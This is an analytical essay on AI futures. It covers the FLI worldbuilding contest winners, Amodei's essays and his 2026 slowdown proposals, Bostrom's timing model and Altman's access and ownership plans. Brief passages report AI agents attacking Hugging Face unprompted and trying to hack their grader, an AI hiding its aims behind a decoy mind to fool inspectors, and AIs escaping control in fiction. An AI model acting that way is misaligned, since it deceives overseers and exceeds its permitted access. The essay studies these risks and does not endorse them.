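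Several people who commented on the announcement thought the rules contradicted each other. One expected superintelligence to arrive within a couple of years of AGI and the world to be totally transformed at about the same time, so they thought no story in which today's powers still balanced each other in 2045 could be plausible. An organiser replied that the contest was meant to be interesting "but not too interesting", and that FLI had kept the rest of the world familiar to vary one thing at a time. That choice is reasonable for a writing exercise, but it discouraged entrants from writing about a superintelligence that simply takes over, which is the version of the premise that Alexander defends.

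### Peace Through Prophecy

*Peace Through Prophecy* won one of the two second prizes. *Imagine A World* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's podcast series about the winning entries, credits it to Jackson Wagner, Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley. Wagner explains in *Improved Governance on the Critical Path to AI Alignment by 2045* (2022) that he took the world's response to Covid-19 as evidence that governments coordinate too badly to develop advanced AI safely. He describes the usual plan among AI safety writers as building an aligned superintelligence first and having it stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. He calls this "a decent Plan A" and built his world around a Plan B, in which governments improve first.

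The improvement begins by accident in 2024, when China encourages its local governments to automate their paperwork with AI. Most provinces make mild reforms, but some use AI models to set tax rates, or combine AI research assistants with *prediction markets*, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. Those provinces grow faster, so their neighbours copy them, and then rival countries do. Each reform makes the next one easier, because a government with better forecasts can see which other reforms would help.

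The United States ends up with a version of *futarchy*, a system that the economist Robin Hanson proposed. Voters still elect Congress, but Congress no longer passes laws or budgets directly. It chooses measures, such as life expectancy, social trust and GDP, and weights them to form an index. Traders then bet on how each proposed law would affect the index.

Suppose one contract will pay a dollar for every point on the index in ten years, and the exchange cancels trades in it if the law fails. A second contract is the same, except that the exchange cancels trades if the law passes. If the first sells for $108 and the second for $105, traders expect the law to add three points to the index. The law then passes automatically, provided that it respects people's rights and is easy to understand. Anyone who thinks the traders are wrong can make money by betting against them.

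This gives people a reason to be honest about the effects of a law, but the prices can mislead. If traders expect a new port to win approval only when trade is booming, the first contract will be worth more even if the port is useless, because the boom raises the index anyway. A commenter on Wagner's post pointed to *Issues with Futarchy* (Vaintrob, 2021), which advised the effective altruism community not to spend resources on promoting the system. Futarchy also leaves the choice of goals to politics, so Congress still has to decide how many dollars of GDP a year of life is worth.

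The arms race continues despite better government. In 2038, AI systems on both sides of the South China Sea interpret ambiguous manoeuvres as threats and advise their own forces to take more aggressive positions, which the other side's systems interpret as further threats. For about a day, China and the United States each wrongly believe that the other is invading. High-level talks resolve the crisis, later called the Flash Crash War. It frightens everyone, and because governments now have good forecasting tools, they quickly work out that AI alignment is the problem to fix. In 2040 they adopt the Delhi Accords, which merge the top AI laboratories into one international research programme called the Alignment Project. In a scenario published in 2026, a treaty also comes before superintelligence.

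The Accords deal with misuse by controlling who can get hold of powerful AI. Governments take over chip factories and supercomputers, ban dangerous research, and protect obvious targets such as nuclear command systems and laboratories that can make viruses. Companies and individuals can still use capable AI over the internet, but they have no access to the hardware or the code.

The Accords also cap inequality. Local communities distribute some public money through *quadratic funding*, which gives more to projects with many supporters. In the standard formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the donations. A library that gets $1 each from 100 people receives $10,000, of which $9,900 is public money, while one that gets $100 from a single donor receives no public money.

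In this world, human institutions with AI assistance deal with all four problems. The least convincing step is from the Flash Crash War to the Accords. Wagner argues that the far future will be so strange that no country can meaningfully win or lose it, so countries have no reason to compete. But a government usually knows whether it is ahead today, and the one in the lead has the most to lose from a merger. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 led to a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests within a year, yet both superpowers kept their weapons laboratories and went on building warheads. A scare of this kind could easily produce a hotline between Washington and Beijing, but merging their best laboratories would require far more from both governments.

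Wagner describes the task as telling the most realistic story possible under unrealistic constraints. He warns readers not to treat his world or any other entry as evidence that the alignment problem will resolve on its own.

### Core Central

The other second prize went to seven researchers connected with two centres at Cambridge, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. In their world, one AI does most of the work of government. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) describes this AI, Core Central, as running on the largest supercomputer ever built, underground in an unclaimed part of Antarctica. It directs Cores for each continent and region, and others for areas of life such as health. Most people rarely notice the Cores and usually deal with Avatars, friendlier AIs that work as teachers, doctors and diplomats.

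The story gives more detail about why countries join such a system than about how the system runs them. Early on, a few AIs escape human control and do limited damage. Governments respond by spending much more on alignment and requiring AI systems to be aligned and explainable. According to reading notes hosted by BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, countries that refuse to agree face sanctions. Researchers also learn to do *intent analysis*, which reveals the steps an AI plans to take towards its goal. They can then reject a plan to stop music piracy by deleting songs from people's memories, even though its aim, protecting musicians, is harmless.

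Once the first AGI has set up the Cores, some governments use them to make decisions, and living standards in those countries rise visibly. John Burden, who co-wrote this world, says in the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode about it that a leader would find it very hard to hold out while neighbouring countries were doing so well. Each country that adopts the Cores puts more pressure on the rest, and by 2043 every government uses them. Because the same system now advises all of them, it can look for decisions that are fair to everyone, and countries begin to cooperate almost without meaning to. At the end of the timeline, they are about to vote on merging into a single state.

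That is a believable account of how countries might give up power without anyone forcing them to. It also resembles the fish farms on Alexander's lake, because each government responds to what its neighbours do, and nobody decides whether the whole world should depend on one machine. Unlike on the lake, joining does make people richer. The harm comes later, if they want to leave and have forgotten how to run a country without the Cores. Burden says he still isn't sure how he feels about the disparity in power between countries that join and those that don't.

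The authors wanted only one such AI because they feared that two would fight. Even if both were trying to help humanity, a slight difference in their values could grow into a power struggle with people caught in the middle. That could happen, but Burden doesn't explain why two systems so much cleverer than human diplomats couldn't reach a compromise, when the Cores negotiate with one another all the time.

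Core Central therefore settles most questions of distribution and international relations. Human regulation limits misuse at first, and later the Cores have so much information that they could presumably detect most misuse themselves. They collect personal data on a huge scale. Burden assumes that people could opt out, but adds that those who do might get fewer benefits. A United Nations agency founded by an AI, the Preservation and Alignment Organisation, checks that the Cores stay aligned and take different cultures into account.

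### To Light

Mako Yass, a programmer and game designer in Auckland, won first prize with *To Light*. By 2045, drones shaped like doves hand out free sachets of Bright Moss, an AI-designed drug that cures most diseases and greatly extends life. People can also have themselves "tempered", a form of mind uploading that lets them live indefinitely and think far better. Everyone owns an equal share of humanity's future resources, including those in space.

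In Yass's scenario, Bright Moss and the rest follow from an inspection of a new AI system. Researchers have learned to read an AI's beliefs directly, so that it answers their questions as honestly as it would answer its own. They ask the system whether people would still exist in a hundred years if it had free use of the internet, and the answer is no. World leaders have ignored abstract warnings for years, but they find this prediction hard to ignore. They form the Allied World for Strong Artificial Intelligence, whose members stop racing one another, develop an aligned AGI together and release it.

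An AI could pass the inspection and still be dangerous. In his *Appendix to a safe path*, Yass warns that a clever AI might build a harmless decoy mind for the inspectors to read and keep its real aims elsewhere. He argues that the method only has to work some of the time, because a single clear confession could be enough to frighten governments into cooperating. That is a good answer for the alliance, but it doesn't help the alliance's researchers later, when they have built a system that passes every inspection and must decide whether to trust it.

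The scenario explains much less about what happens after the launch. In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode on his world, Yass is asked how the equal shares would work and says, "we don't know and we need to figure it out very soon". He hopes wealth would stay fairly equal if everyone started with the same amount and had excellent financial advice, but he thinks people might still need ongoing redistribution. On governance, he says an AI with humanity's interests at heart would hand control straight back to people. Since people want different things, he would turn to *cooperative bargaining theory*, the mathematics of how parties with different aims can reach agreement.

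The theory's best-known rule, proposed by the mathematician John Nash, is to pick the deal that maximises the product of what each side gains compared with having no deal. If two countries are dividing $100 billion and neither gets anything without an agreement, each receives $50 billion. If the first country could get $40 billion on its own, the product is (*x* − 40)(100 − *x*), where *x* is that country's share in billions. This is largest when *x* is 70, so the first country gets $70 billion and the other gets $30 billion. Applied to a whole planet, the rule would give more to whoever could do best without an agreement, such as a country that already had most of the computers. It would give equal shares only if somebody first decided that existing advantages don't count.

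Yass also includes people who refuse the new technology and live in simpler communities. Nobody pressures them to take the drug, although others hope to persuade them. In a comment on Wagner's survey of the finalists, Yass mentions that the first distribution of Bright Moss was illegal. Whoever distributed it evidently decided that it was too valuable to wait for the law, and the story depends on that decision having been right.

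### Did separate questions make a difference?

The table shows what deals with each problem in the three worlds.

| | Distribution | Geopolitics | Misuse | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace Through Prophecy | Treaty caps on inequality, local funding schemes | The Delhi Accords | Controls on chips, laboratories and access | Legislatures and prediction markets with AI advice |
| Core Central | The Cores | Sanctions at first, then the Cores | Regulation at first, then probably the Cores | The Cores, with a UN agency checking them |
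| To Light | Equal shares by an unknown method | A human alliance | The alliance's ban on risky research, then presumably the AI | The AI returns control to people by an unknown method |

In all three, people have to cooperate before the AI can help, and none leaves everything to an aligned superintelligence. FLI's questions are probably part of the reason, because an author who must explain how the world avoided an arms race will think about treaties, inspections or sanctions. Without such questions, an author can start the story after the danger has passed.

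But the contest's questions didn't determine the entrants' answers. FLI asked how wealth had become more or less equal, and Yass described the result without knowing how people would get there. The Core Central team had to invent institutions, and in their world an AI invented one of the most important. Wagner already believed that better government should come before superintelligence, and might have written much the same story without the questions. Yass held nearly the opposite view. When a reader complained that a good future should be about democracy, renewable energy and a fairer economy, Yass replied in the comments on his *Appendix to a safe path* that making such reforms especially important to history "would not have been honest".

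Three entries out of 144 are a tiny and unusual sample. The judges picked them for their quality, so they may explain their politics more carefully than most. Their writers include professional AI risk researchers and people who post on AI safety forums, who know the standard objections to a machine that solves everything. All entrants followed the same rules, so there is no comparison group without them. To measure the effect of asking separate questions, FLI could have given half the entrants one open question, such as "How did things turn out well?", and then had readers count the unexplained solutions in each entry without knowing which half it came from.

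The other entries varied a good deal. *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest* (Wagner) describes one finalist that keeps AGI away from practical affairs while narrower AI remakes the world, another that chooses its government by lot, and a Kenyan team's entry that replaces today's countries with "digital nations". *Timeline to 2045* (dw2, 2022), which an entrant posted on his blog, credits safe AGI to a worldwide human project built around a set of published principles. These examples show that some entrants imagined other ways to a good future, but not how many of the 144 did.

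Winning a prize isn't strong evidence that a world would work. The host of the Future of Life Institute podcast said that *To Light* stood out for its imaginative storytelling, its inventions and its attention to AI safety, but FLI says it doesn't endorse the ideas in any of the winning worlds. In notes hosted by BlueDot Impact, the writer gave up trying to understand what a Core was and found the exercise less helpful than expected. This is partly a complaint about clarity, but it also matters for governance, because citizens would find it hard to hold a system to account if they couldn't understand what it was.

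### Testing Core Central and Peace Through Prophecy

Core Central relies on AI the most, because the Cores run the world from day to day. The drug in *To Light*, by contrast, would keep working if the AI that designed it disappeared.

Small failures of alignment wouldn't ruin this world. If a Core that runs schools becomes obsessed with gardening, to adapt one of Burden's examples, the Preservation and Alignment Organisation may notice, and Core Central can remove the faulty part or reassign it. A fault in Core Central would be much worse. Some of the organisation's officers are Avatars, which take instructions from the Cores they are supposed to check. The human officers could still warn governments, but those governments would all be using the same system. Burden accepts that the organisation can only keep an aligned system aligned, so the world's peace and prosperity depend on whether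 the builders aligned Core Central correctly at the start.

Disagreement over the target would damage self-government more than living standards. Most people, whatever their views on world politics, would want the Cores to keep improving hospitals. But Core Central favours a more united world, and may nudge societies towards it with measures that are unpopular at first. Some people in the story want weaker, independent AIs of their own instead. Burden hopes the system would address their concerns, and otherwise leaves the matter to the future. Better management would not address those concerns if people don't want Core Central to run their lives.

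The worst outcome would be for a single holder to control the supercomputer, because that holder would also control the administration of every country and the personal data of everyone who had opted in. Putting the supercomputer in unclaimed territory at least means that no country owns the land it stands on. Burden recognizes the danger of totalitarianism and hopes that humans and AI would keep each other in check.

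*Peace Through Prophecy* relies on AI the least, and its world would work better than the others if its AI were only partly aligned. The story already includes military systems that nearly start a war, and people end the crisis by talking. Prediction markets can run with human traders, and treaty inspectors can count chip factories. AI advisers with hidden aims could still do serious harm by persuading traders that a bad law was good, because laws with good forecasts pass automatically. A vote in Congress before each law took effect would give people a chance to catch the mistake, but it would slow lawmaking somewhat.

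People would still argue about goals. Voters who thought the index gave too much weight to GDP and too little to health could elect a Congress to change it. The next Congress could change it back, so nobody would have to settle the question permanently.

This world is most vulnerable to one party taking control of its AI. To stop anyone from building dangerous AI, the Delhi Accords put the best researchers, the chip factories and the most advanced systems under one international programme. The provisions Wagner lists restrict everyone outside the programme but include no rule for removing the people who run it. If one government took over the programme's laboratories, the others would already have given up most of what they needed to compete. The danger would grow as the research succeeded. By 2045 the Alignment Project has released only slightly superhuman systems, with strict limits, and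 is still working on how to make a superintelligence safe. Wagner thinks even his well-governed world might fail at that. If it succeeds, the member governments will have to agree on whose instructions the superintelligence should follow.

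## Cures, growth and peace in Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace"

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude, wrote *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024 about what the world could look like five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives, if everything goes right. The future he describes is similar to those in the fiction Wagner, Burden and Yass wrote to fit a set of contest rules, but he presents it as something his own industry might bring about.

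Amodei defines powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments. It works on its own for days or weeks, and millions of copies run at once, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A single copy might only just count as a superintelligence, but millions working together surely would.

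He is much surer of some of his hopes than of others.

| Area | What he hopes for within 5 to 10 years | How sure he is |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and health | 50 to 100 years of progress, which would end most cancer and nearly all natural infectious disease and double the human lifespan to 150 | Most confident |
| Neuroscience and mental health | Cures for most mental illness | Nearly as confident |
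| Development and poverty | Half of the health gains reach even the poorest countries, whose economies grow by 20% a year | Optimistic about health, only hopeful about growth |
| Peace and governance | Democracies have the upper hand, with fairer courts and better public services | Doesn't expect it by default |
| Work and meaning | A new way to share wealth once human labour has lost its value | Has no clear answer |

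Amodei assumes in the essay that AI is aligned. He remarks that an aligned AI wouldn't want to break laws or harm people to get results, and he discusses unaligned AI in his writing about risks instead. Like Hassabis, he would have AI do the science but leave much of the politics to people. He doubts that an AI could plan a whole economy, and he doesn't think governments should hand over economic policy even if it could.

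### How much does being smarter help?

Amodei rejects the idea that powerful AI would transform the world within days, and also the idea that it would add very little. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. In the same way, a laboratory with plenty of intelligence may find that something else holds it back. He lists five such limits:

- *The speed of the outside world.* Cells and animals live at a fixed pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
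- *Missing data.* Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few collider results to choose between them.
- *Complexity.* In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they grow tenfold each day, measuring a thousand times more precisely buys only three more days of forecast.
- *Human constraints.* Laws, habits and governments slow things down, often for good reasons.
- *Physical laws.* Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors.

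Kelly used cells and colliders to argue that intelligence alone doesn't produce progress. Amodei accepts both examples and still expects biology to move about ten times faster. He estimates that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. These include mRNA vaccines and the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The same researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Scientists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool.

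CRISPR is weaker evidence than he suggests, because part of that delay came from a lack of data. Biologists worked out what CRISPR does for bacteria in the mid-2000s, after noticing that pieces of it match the DNA of viruses. A cleverer scientist in 1990 would have had few virus sequences to compare CRISPR with.

Amodei is more willing to believe in 1,000 years of progress in a decade than in 100 years of progress in one year. The average rate is the same, but some experiments can't start until earlier ones finish. Suppose a cure takes three rounds of tests, each lasting eight months and building on the one before. The cure takes at least two years, but enough researchers could develop a hundred such cures in the same two years. Extra intelligence lets more projects run at once, but it shortens a project only if better planning makes a round unnecessary.

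A LessWrong commenter on *Machines of Loving Grace* doubted that anyone could be so confident about these bottlenecks, since AI would put far more intellectual labour into each problem than civilisation has ever spent on one. This is a fair criticism of the timetable, as Amodei himself expects intelligence to get around most of the limits eventually. The criticism is less persuasive about human constraints, because getting around those can mean overruling people.

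### Malaria, from the laboratory to the village

Efforts against malaria face every limit on the list except physical law. The parasite changes form as it moves from the mosquito to a person's liver and then to the blood, so a vaccine that works at one stage may fail at the next. Researchers need better data on all the stages. Amodei expects AI to help as a "virtual biologist" that invents measuring techniques and directs experiments carried out by robots or human assistants. It could test hundreds of vaccine designs at once, but each animal study would still take months.

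Amodei blames much of the slowness of human trials on drugs that barely work, because it takes a huge study to tell a small benefit from chance. As a rule of thumb, halving the effect quadruples the number of volunteers a trial needs, so an excellent vaccine would get through quickly. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for Covid-19 in nine months, and he thinks they arguably should have taken about two. In an ordinary malaria field trial, though, volunteers have to live through a malaria season before researchers know whether the vaccine protected them.

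Someone would still have to deliver a malaria vaccine. A single-dose vaccine would take only one visit, while patients need today's treatments every time they catch the disease. AI could forecast outbreaks and plan supply routes, but it couldn't easily stop officials from selling the doses or persuade parents who distrust the vaccine. Amodei expects this kind of corruption and distrust. He guesses that half of the benefits could reach the poorest countries within five to ten years, but only with a huge effort by charities, governments and AI companies.

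He also mentions a way to skip most of the delivery. A *gene drive* is a genetic change that spreads through a wild population because nearly all offspring inherit it, and it could be used to wipe out the mosquitoes that carry malaria. This would be the quickest way past the human constraints, because it would take one or a few releases instead of millions of visits. But it would also give the fewest people a say, because mosquitoes cross borders and a country that released the modified ones would be deciding for its neighbours too.

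### Growth and democracy don't follow automatically

Amodei would consider it a terrible moral failure if AI enriched the developed world and did little for everyone else. When he wrote the essay, annual GDP per person was about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. In what he calls a dream scenario, developing economies grow by 20% a year, half of it from better economic decisions and half from new technology. He calculates that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's level at the time in five to ten years.

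Sub-Saharan Africa would need at least ten years to match China's output per person, which was about $13,000. At 20% growth a year, the region's $2,000 per person becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. If its population also keeps growing by about 2.5% a year, the ten-year figure is only $9,700. Amodei's precedent is the East Asian economies that grew by about 10% a year in the late twentieth century. Human planners chose the policies behind that growth, so good decisions clearly help, but nobody knows whether better ones could double the rate. Governments might also reject the "AI finance ministers" he imagines.

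Within rich countries, Amodei expects markets to make new treatments cheaper and voters to demand access to them. Sharing wealth is harder, because once AI can do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people, most people may be unable to earn a living. He suspects that a universal basic income would be only a small part of the answer. He also sketches a capitalist economy of AI systems that would give people resources for whatever the systems judged worth rewarding, with those judgments ultimately based on human values. He thinks it would take a lot of experimentation to know whether such schemes make sense.

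He is least confident about peace and government. He sees no strong reason to think that AI favours democracy, because it can help both sides in a conflict and could improve the propaganda and surveillance that autocrats use. In medicine, by contrast, no opponent uses the same technology to counter the treatment.

Amodei sounds more hopeful at the end of the essay, where he recalls Banks's novel *The Player of Games*. In it, a man from the Culture defeats a brutal empire's ruler at the game that decides who governs the empire. Amodei thinks the Culture's values win in the long run because fairness and cooperation build on themselves in a way that destructive impulses don't. A novel is poor evidence for that, and earlier in the essay he called the triumph of liberal democracy "perhaps not even likely".

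### A coalition of democracies

Amodei doesn't expect AI to secure democracy by default, so he wants a coalition of democracies to do it. He calls this the "entente strategy", after the title of a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American research institute. The coalition would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only temporarily, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to build military superiority, and would share AI's benefits with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they too were better off giving up the competition. He calls the best outcome an "eternal 1991", meaning a world in which democracies keep the upper hand.

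Amodei's coalition would end arms races partly by force and partly by making a good offer, whereas Alexander's Gardener ends them because nobody can resist it. If the coalition fully succeeded, it would come close to being a singleton.

An autocrat has good reasons to refuse the offer. Amodei also hopes that uncensored AI will give everyone a superhuman adviser on toppling dictators, so a ruler who accepted the deal would get cures for his people, but the AI that came with them would help his people remove him. He would also have to trust the coalition to keep sharing after he had given up the means to force it to share. If he expects its lead to become overwhelming, it is safest for him to steal its technology or sabotage its data centres before that happens.

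The democracies' lead in AI may be too short for Amodei's plan. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind the best American ones. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic describes the democracies' lead as substantial in computing power but narrower in model intelligence. The limits Amodei describes apply to weapons as well as medicine, because factories take time to build and armies take time to train. A lead of a few months might give a decisive advantage in cyberattacks, which mostly happen on computers, but probably not on the battlefield. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the wider assumption that whoever reaches AGI first wins.

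The strategy also needs the coalition to stick to its own policy. The US is the coalition's most important member, and controls on semiconductors are one of the strategy's main tools. About a year after Amodei published the plan, Phenomenal World (2025) reported that the US government had abruptly reversed those controls. Security experts and former officials of the first Trump administration protested in a letter to the commerce secretary.

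Even a united coalition could abuse its power. Amodei suggests using AI to monitor courts and police for rights violations, but a government that wanted to violate those rights could switch off the monitor. He has since paid more attention to this danger. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, his June 2026 writing presents the state as both a legitimate protector and a possible tool of tyranny.

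The coalition might also be much smaller in practice. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, judges that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier. If so, the other democracies would depend on one government and two firms, which is uncomfortably close to depending on a single holder.

### From scaling quickly to slowing down

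In January 2026, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes as a sequel to the 2024 essay. The new essay's title comes from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence without destroying themselves. Amodei had shifted from mainly describing what AI could do for people to doubting that their social and political systems were mature enough for the power they were about to receive. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

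That June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. If lawmakers move at that speed, laws can't keep up with AI, so either lawmakers have to act faster or AI has to slow down.

By September he wanted AI to slow down, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, which could outrun people's ability to control it. Second, that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to, and had tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

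He proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government support. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from such weak models. He believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk now that researchers can study deception and cheating in real systems.

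His view of self-improving AI had changed too. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, Amodei expected it to have a smaller effect than readers might imagine, because factors other than intelligence would limit it. He was talking about science outside AI, so he may have been right about that and still have good reason to worry now. His five limits slow cures more than dangers, since the need for clinical trials delays a new drug but wouldn't delay a network of hijacked computers.

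Amodei still wants the coalition of democracies to stay ahead, but no longer by scaling quickly, as he proposed in 2024. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he now insists that a slowdown mustn't let China overtake, and backs tighter chip controls, protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a rival's outputs. If the democracies lead by only several months and slow down by a year or two, they will lose that lead unless these measures slow China down by nearly as much.

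Neither government welcomed the idea. Alberto reports that President Trump refused a slowdown and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve American dominance. The two countries did set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a modest step typical of the response to a scare.

Others objected to who was making the argument. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't think the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. Even if Amodei is entirely sincere, a slowdown that keeps every company in its present position helps the leading company.

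In November, Amodei asked for binding rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under his proposal, as described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could block the training or release of unsafe models, and companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic also postponed training its own next model by at least six weeks.

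Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban any AI too powerful for people to control. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful developers can make the risks very small. The missing argument matters because a 90-day wait only helps if researchers can find and fix what is wrong in that time.

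### Which of these goods need a superintelligence?

Amodei measures medical progress with powerful AI by what human biologists would have achieved unaided over the next 50 to 100 years, so by his own account most of the cures would come without it, only later. He thinks the same is true of mental illness. Human campaigns have already eradicated smallpox and nearly eradicated polio.

Some of Amodei's figures go further than the trends he cites. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year, and he thinks AI could bring a reduction of 95% or more, which would take about 150 years at that rate. He also defends a lifespan of 150 by noting that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. That increase came mostly from preventing early deaths, as he acknowledges, and slowing ageing is a different problem. Of all his medical hopes, slowing ageing is the most likely to need research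 far beyond human ability.

Growth in poor countries depends on good policy and the spread of technology, both of which have happened without AI. Peace and democracy require political work even with a superintelligence. For most of these goals, a superintelligence would mainly add speed, which matters a great deal to people who are already ill.

### How much risk is speed worth?

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom (2026) starts from those deaths in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. He rejects the common comparison between building a superintelligence and playing Russian roulette.

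In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. A successful superintelligence would lower everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Suppose launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately. Launching it then increases the average person's expected years of life if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true when *x* is below about 97%.

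The 97% limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If the superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. It also depends on caring as much about distant years as about near ones. If each year of life counts for 3% less than the year before, the limit falls to about 44%.

Bostrom then considers waiting for safety research to reduce the risk. He finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is short if safety research moves very fast, because the risk soon falls, and also if it moves very slowly, because waiting achieves little. In many cases he would move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. Amodei wants to slow down earlier, before models reach critical levels of ability, but both think the value of a delay depends on the research done during it.

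The model in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people alive today. Critics on LessWrong pointed out that those people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom's earlier work found that very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely and everyone who might ever live counts equally. In the forum version of the paper, he warns that a final judgment would need to consider important factors he leaves out.

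Another reader called the comparison a false choice between superintelligence and stagnation. The reader argued that people could use more limited AI to improve medicine and make better decisions, and that each improvement would make later gambles less reckless. Bostrom considers rising life expectancy without advanced AI as a separate case, but he gets his 97% figure by assuming that people who forgo superintelligence never get the new treatments.

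Suppose slower research would eventually produce the same treatments with no risk of extinction. If it takes 20 years, then at his death rates about 39% of people die while they wait, and the rest live for another 1,400 years on average. The average for everyone is about 865 years, so launching now is better only if the risk of extinction is below 38%.

| Slower research produces the same treatments after | Launching now adds expected years of life if the risk is below |
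|---|---|
| 10 years | 21% |
| 20 years | 38% |
| 40 years | 61% |
| 100 years | 89% |
| Never | 97% |

The objection is therefore a serious one, especially if limited AI can do much of what Amodei hopes for. A risk of 50% would be acceptable if the alternative took 40 years but far too high if it took 20. The objection's weakness is that it assumes slower research carries no risk. The same reader feared that limited AI would spread the means of mass destruction, and that perhaps only a singleton could stop it. The slower path also requires every country that could build a superintelligence to hold back, including any that would rather take the 50% risk than come second.

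## Cheap access and shared ownership in Sam Altman's proposals

Amodei wants democracies to keep the lead in AI. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wants everyone to have cheap access to superintelligence. He has also proposed giving every American adult a stake in the companies that profit from AI. He leaves much of the politics to people, so his plans depend heavily on people keeping enough power to do it.

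### Alignment first, then access

Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* suggests two steps. The first is to solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably act towards what "we collectively really want over the long-term". The second is to make superintelligence cheap, widely available, and not too concentrated with any person, company or country.

These steps use different kinds of alignment. The first needs value alignment, meaning an AI that pursues what people collectively want. In the second, Altman wants users to have a lot of freedom, so the AI would mostly do what each of them asks, within "broad bounds society has to decide on". If a landlord asks for the fastest legal way to evict forty tenants, those bounds determine whether the AI helps. People have to work out what they collectively want before anyone can finish the first step, and they have to agree on the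 bounds before the second. Altman would like the world to start discussing both questions soon, but he doesn't say who would decide the answers.

Altman's example of misaligned AI is the social media feed, which keeps people scrolling by exploiting their short-term preferences at the expense of their long-term ones. Companies make money when people scroll, so the feeds may have done what their operators wanted. If so, they were aligned with the companies' intentions and still harmed users. A company that rents out a superintelligence could have similar reasons to keep its customers hooked.

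Altman doesn't expect the superintelligence to govern. He writes that with abundant intelligence and energy "(and good governance)", people could in theory have anything else. He mentions governance only in parentheses, although OpenAI can't supply it. Altman relies on billions of people to use AI, notice what goes wrong and adapt, rather than on a guardian as Yudkowsky does. He accepts that some things will go really wrong. This approach suits mistakes that people can survive and undo, such as a bad law or a wave of fraud, but it is poorly suited to engineered pandemics. Zvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, praises Altman for sharing his thinking but complains that he tries to reassure readers when the default outcome is not fine.

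Less than a year later, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) described a different order, in which OpenAI works on alignment while releasing each generation of AI so that society can adjust before the next. Altman expects periods when developers will have to work with governments to solve a serious problem before going further. He also wants democratic processes, and not just AI companies, to make the key decisions about AI. Releasing models while still working on alignment is closer to how OpenAI has always operated, since it sold access to its models long before anyone could guarantee what they would do. But releasing AI in stages only works if each model's faults show up while they are still small.

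### A fund for every American adult

Altman doesn't think technology alone will spread wealth widely. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI* (2025) quotes his view that greater equality "does not seem technologically determined". He suggested giving everyone a "compute budget", an allowance of computing power for using AI.

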